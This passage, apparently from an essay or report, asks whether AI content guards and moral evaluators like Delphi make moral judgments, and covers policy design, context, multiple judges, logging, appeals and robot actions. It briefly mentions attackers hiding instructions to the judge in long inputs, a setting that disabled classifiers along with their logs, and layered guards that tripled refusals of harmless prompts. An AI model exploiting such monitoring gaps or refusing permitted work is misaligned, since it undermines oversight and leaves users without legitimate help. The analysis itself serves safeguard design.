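In CourtGuard, two language-model agents argue and a third decides, which looks more like the persuasion between people that Haidt describes. It isn't clear that the arguing helps much, since CourtGuard was only slightly better at detecting Wikipedia vandalism than the general model it is built on.

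### Is a guard's verdict a moral judgment?

Haidt defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character as good or bad by standards that a culture treats as obligatory. A guard does something similar when it classifies each request or model response as acceptable or not, often by standards that most people would call moral, such as not encouraging suicide. It may give no reasons, but on Haidt's account neither do many people, so a lack of reasons alone doesn't rule out calling its verdicts moral judgments.

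A guard also has to fill gaps in its policy. For example, a rule against content that "enables" a crime needs a threshold for how much help is too much. If the policy's writers don't set that threshold, the guard's training in effect determines it.

But a guard enforces whatever rules its operator lists, whether or not they are moral ones. One rule in DynaGuard's training data is "Do not give discounts", and breaking it isn't immoral. Fable 5's guard against distillation partly protects Anthropic from competitors. The constitution for Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier lists planning an assassination as harmless because other safeguards handle it. And when a developer deletes the rule against self-harm, Llama Guard is supposed to label instructions for self-harm "safe", so its label depends on the rules it was given and isn't a moral judgment about self-harm.

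The case against crediting a guard with moral judgment is stronger. A guard checks whether content breaks a policy, and the people who wrote the policy made most of the moral judgments in advance. Gaps in the policy are an exception, but they are more a reason to write better policies than to credit the guard with a conscience. An operator shouldn't present a "safe" verdict as ethical approval, because it means only that the guard found no violation of its policy in the text it checked.

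### What to give the judge

Designers of moral evaluators should keep the rules in a form that people can read and replace. Changing Delphi's standards took thousands of new human judgments, whereas changing those of a guard that takes its policy as input requires only new text. But designers also have to check that the evaluator uses the rules it is given. When Li and colleagues deleted the rule that a conversation broke, DynaGuard correctly changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. The same test would work on a moral evaluator, and for neural evaluators it is the nearest substitute for Dennis and colleagues' proofs.

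A policy that is easy to read and replace can still be bad, and someone can easily swap it for a worse one. Requiring two people to approve each change would help against accidents, but not against misuse by the system's owner, which is the case that worried Vanderelst and Winfield.

The judge also needs context. Anthropic's exchange classifiers, which read each reply together with its prompt, had less than half the older system's rate of serious failures. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear depends on whether the input mentions the child. For a robot, the context would include what it has been asked to do, what it has already done and who is nearby.

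Giving the judge more text won't supply every missing fact. The models in Campbell's study, for example, couldn't verify that the students were defenders. Longer inputs also give an attacker more places to hide instructions to the judge. Some of what matters may also be lost when a situation is written down. Talat and colleagues cite a study in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

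### More than one judge

A second judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic got a large improvement from combining a probe that reads activations with a classifier that reads text, but only a small one from combining two text classifiers. Delphi wrongly labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, and adding two more models trained on the same American judgments would probably not correct that mistake.

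Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Haidt's model predicts that people will lean toward a verdict they already know, so a reviewer should judge a case before seeing what the machine decided. However, CourtGuard's legal expert read the system's reasoning before judging.

False alarms add up when every judge has a veto. In one test of layered safeguards, adding a guard to the generating model more than tripled the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered. Moral questions add a further difficulty, because two judges may disagree without either being mistaken. A third judge can break the tie, but only according to whichever values it happened to learn.

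### Responses, records and appeals

A veto is safe only when doing nothing is safe. This is usually the case for a chatbot, but standing still can be the worst choice for a robot, such as when someone is about to walk into a hole. An evaluator for robots therefore needs other responses. Vanderelst and Winfield's assistant can point, and Arkin's governor can request a new plan. Deployed guards provide some evidence that milder responses work, since Anthropic's fallback gave many blocked users a usable answer from a weaker model.

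These responses have drawbacks. A robot may have no weaker but safer substitute to take over. Advice works only if the system receiving it follows it, and Huang and colleagues never tested how their advising guard affects replies to dangerous requests. Every extra response also gives more power to whoever controls the judge. The protest over Anthropic's hidden safeguards suggests that users should be able to see which response the judge has used.

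The system should record every verdict, including the ones that let something through. Anthropic's contractor problem lasted so long partly because the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off their log. A designer should keep the two separate, so that if the judge stops running, the log shows a gap. For a judge like Vanderelst and Winfield's, the log should include what the system predicted for each option, so that investigators can compare the predictions with what happened. A complete log shows only that the judge ran. Checking whether its verdicts were right requires keeping some of the underlying conversations or video, which intrudes on people's privacy.

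People should also be able to appeal a guard's verdict. Talat and colleagues treat the right to contest a verdict as essential to ethics, and note that EU data protection law lets citizens challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. Anthropic collects reports of mistaken blocks but does not promise a decision on them. Such complaints can also help improve a system. The corrected version of Delphi improved partly because of queries that the public had typed in.

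An appeal comes too late once a robot has taken a physical action. Appeals also mostly help users whose harmless questions were blocked, since they know about the block and can object. The victim of a fraud that the guard let through will probably never learn that a guard was involved, so regular audits of what the guard lets through would have to replace the appeals that such victims can't make.

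### Judging text and choosing actions

Guards and Delphi both judge descriptions. When Delphi approves of killing a bear to save a child, someone has already established that there is a bear, that the child is in danger and that killing the bear would help. A robot has to work this out for itself. A text judge attached to a robot would be only as good as the software that describes the scene to it, and the guards' record provides very little evidence of how good that software would be.

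A guard's score also does not rank the available options, because it measures confidence that something breaks a rule, not how bad the result would be. Suppose a robot sees someone walking toward the hole, writes down two plans and has a guard score each one. The numbers here are invented, except for the severities, which come from the rescue robot.

| Plan | Guard's score for a violation | Severity for the human |
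|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.01 | 10 |
| Step into the person's path and collide | 0.40 | 4 |

A robot choosing between standing still and deliberately colliding with someone would stand still if it picked the plan with the lower guard score. This could happen even if the guard made no error, because standing still breaks no rule about physical contact and the collision might. To choose well, the robot would have to predict what each plan will lead to and have a scale for comparing the results. Vanderelst, Winfield, Dennis and Fisher built both for very small worlds, and deployed guards provide almost no evidence about whether either would work in a large one.
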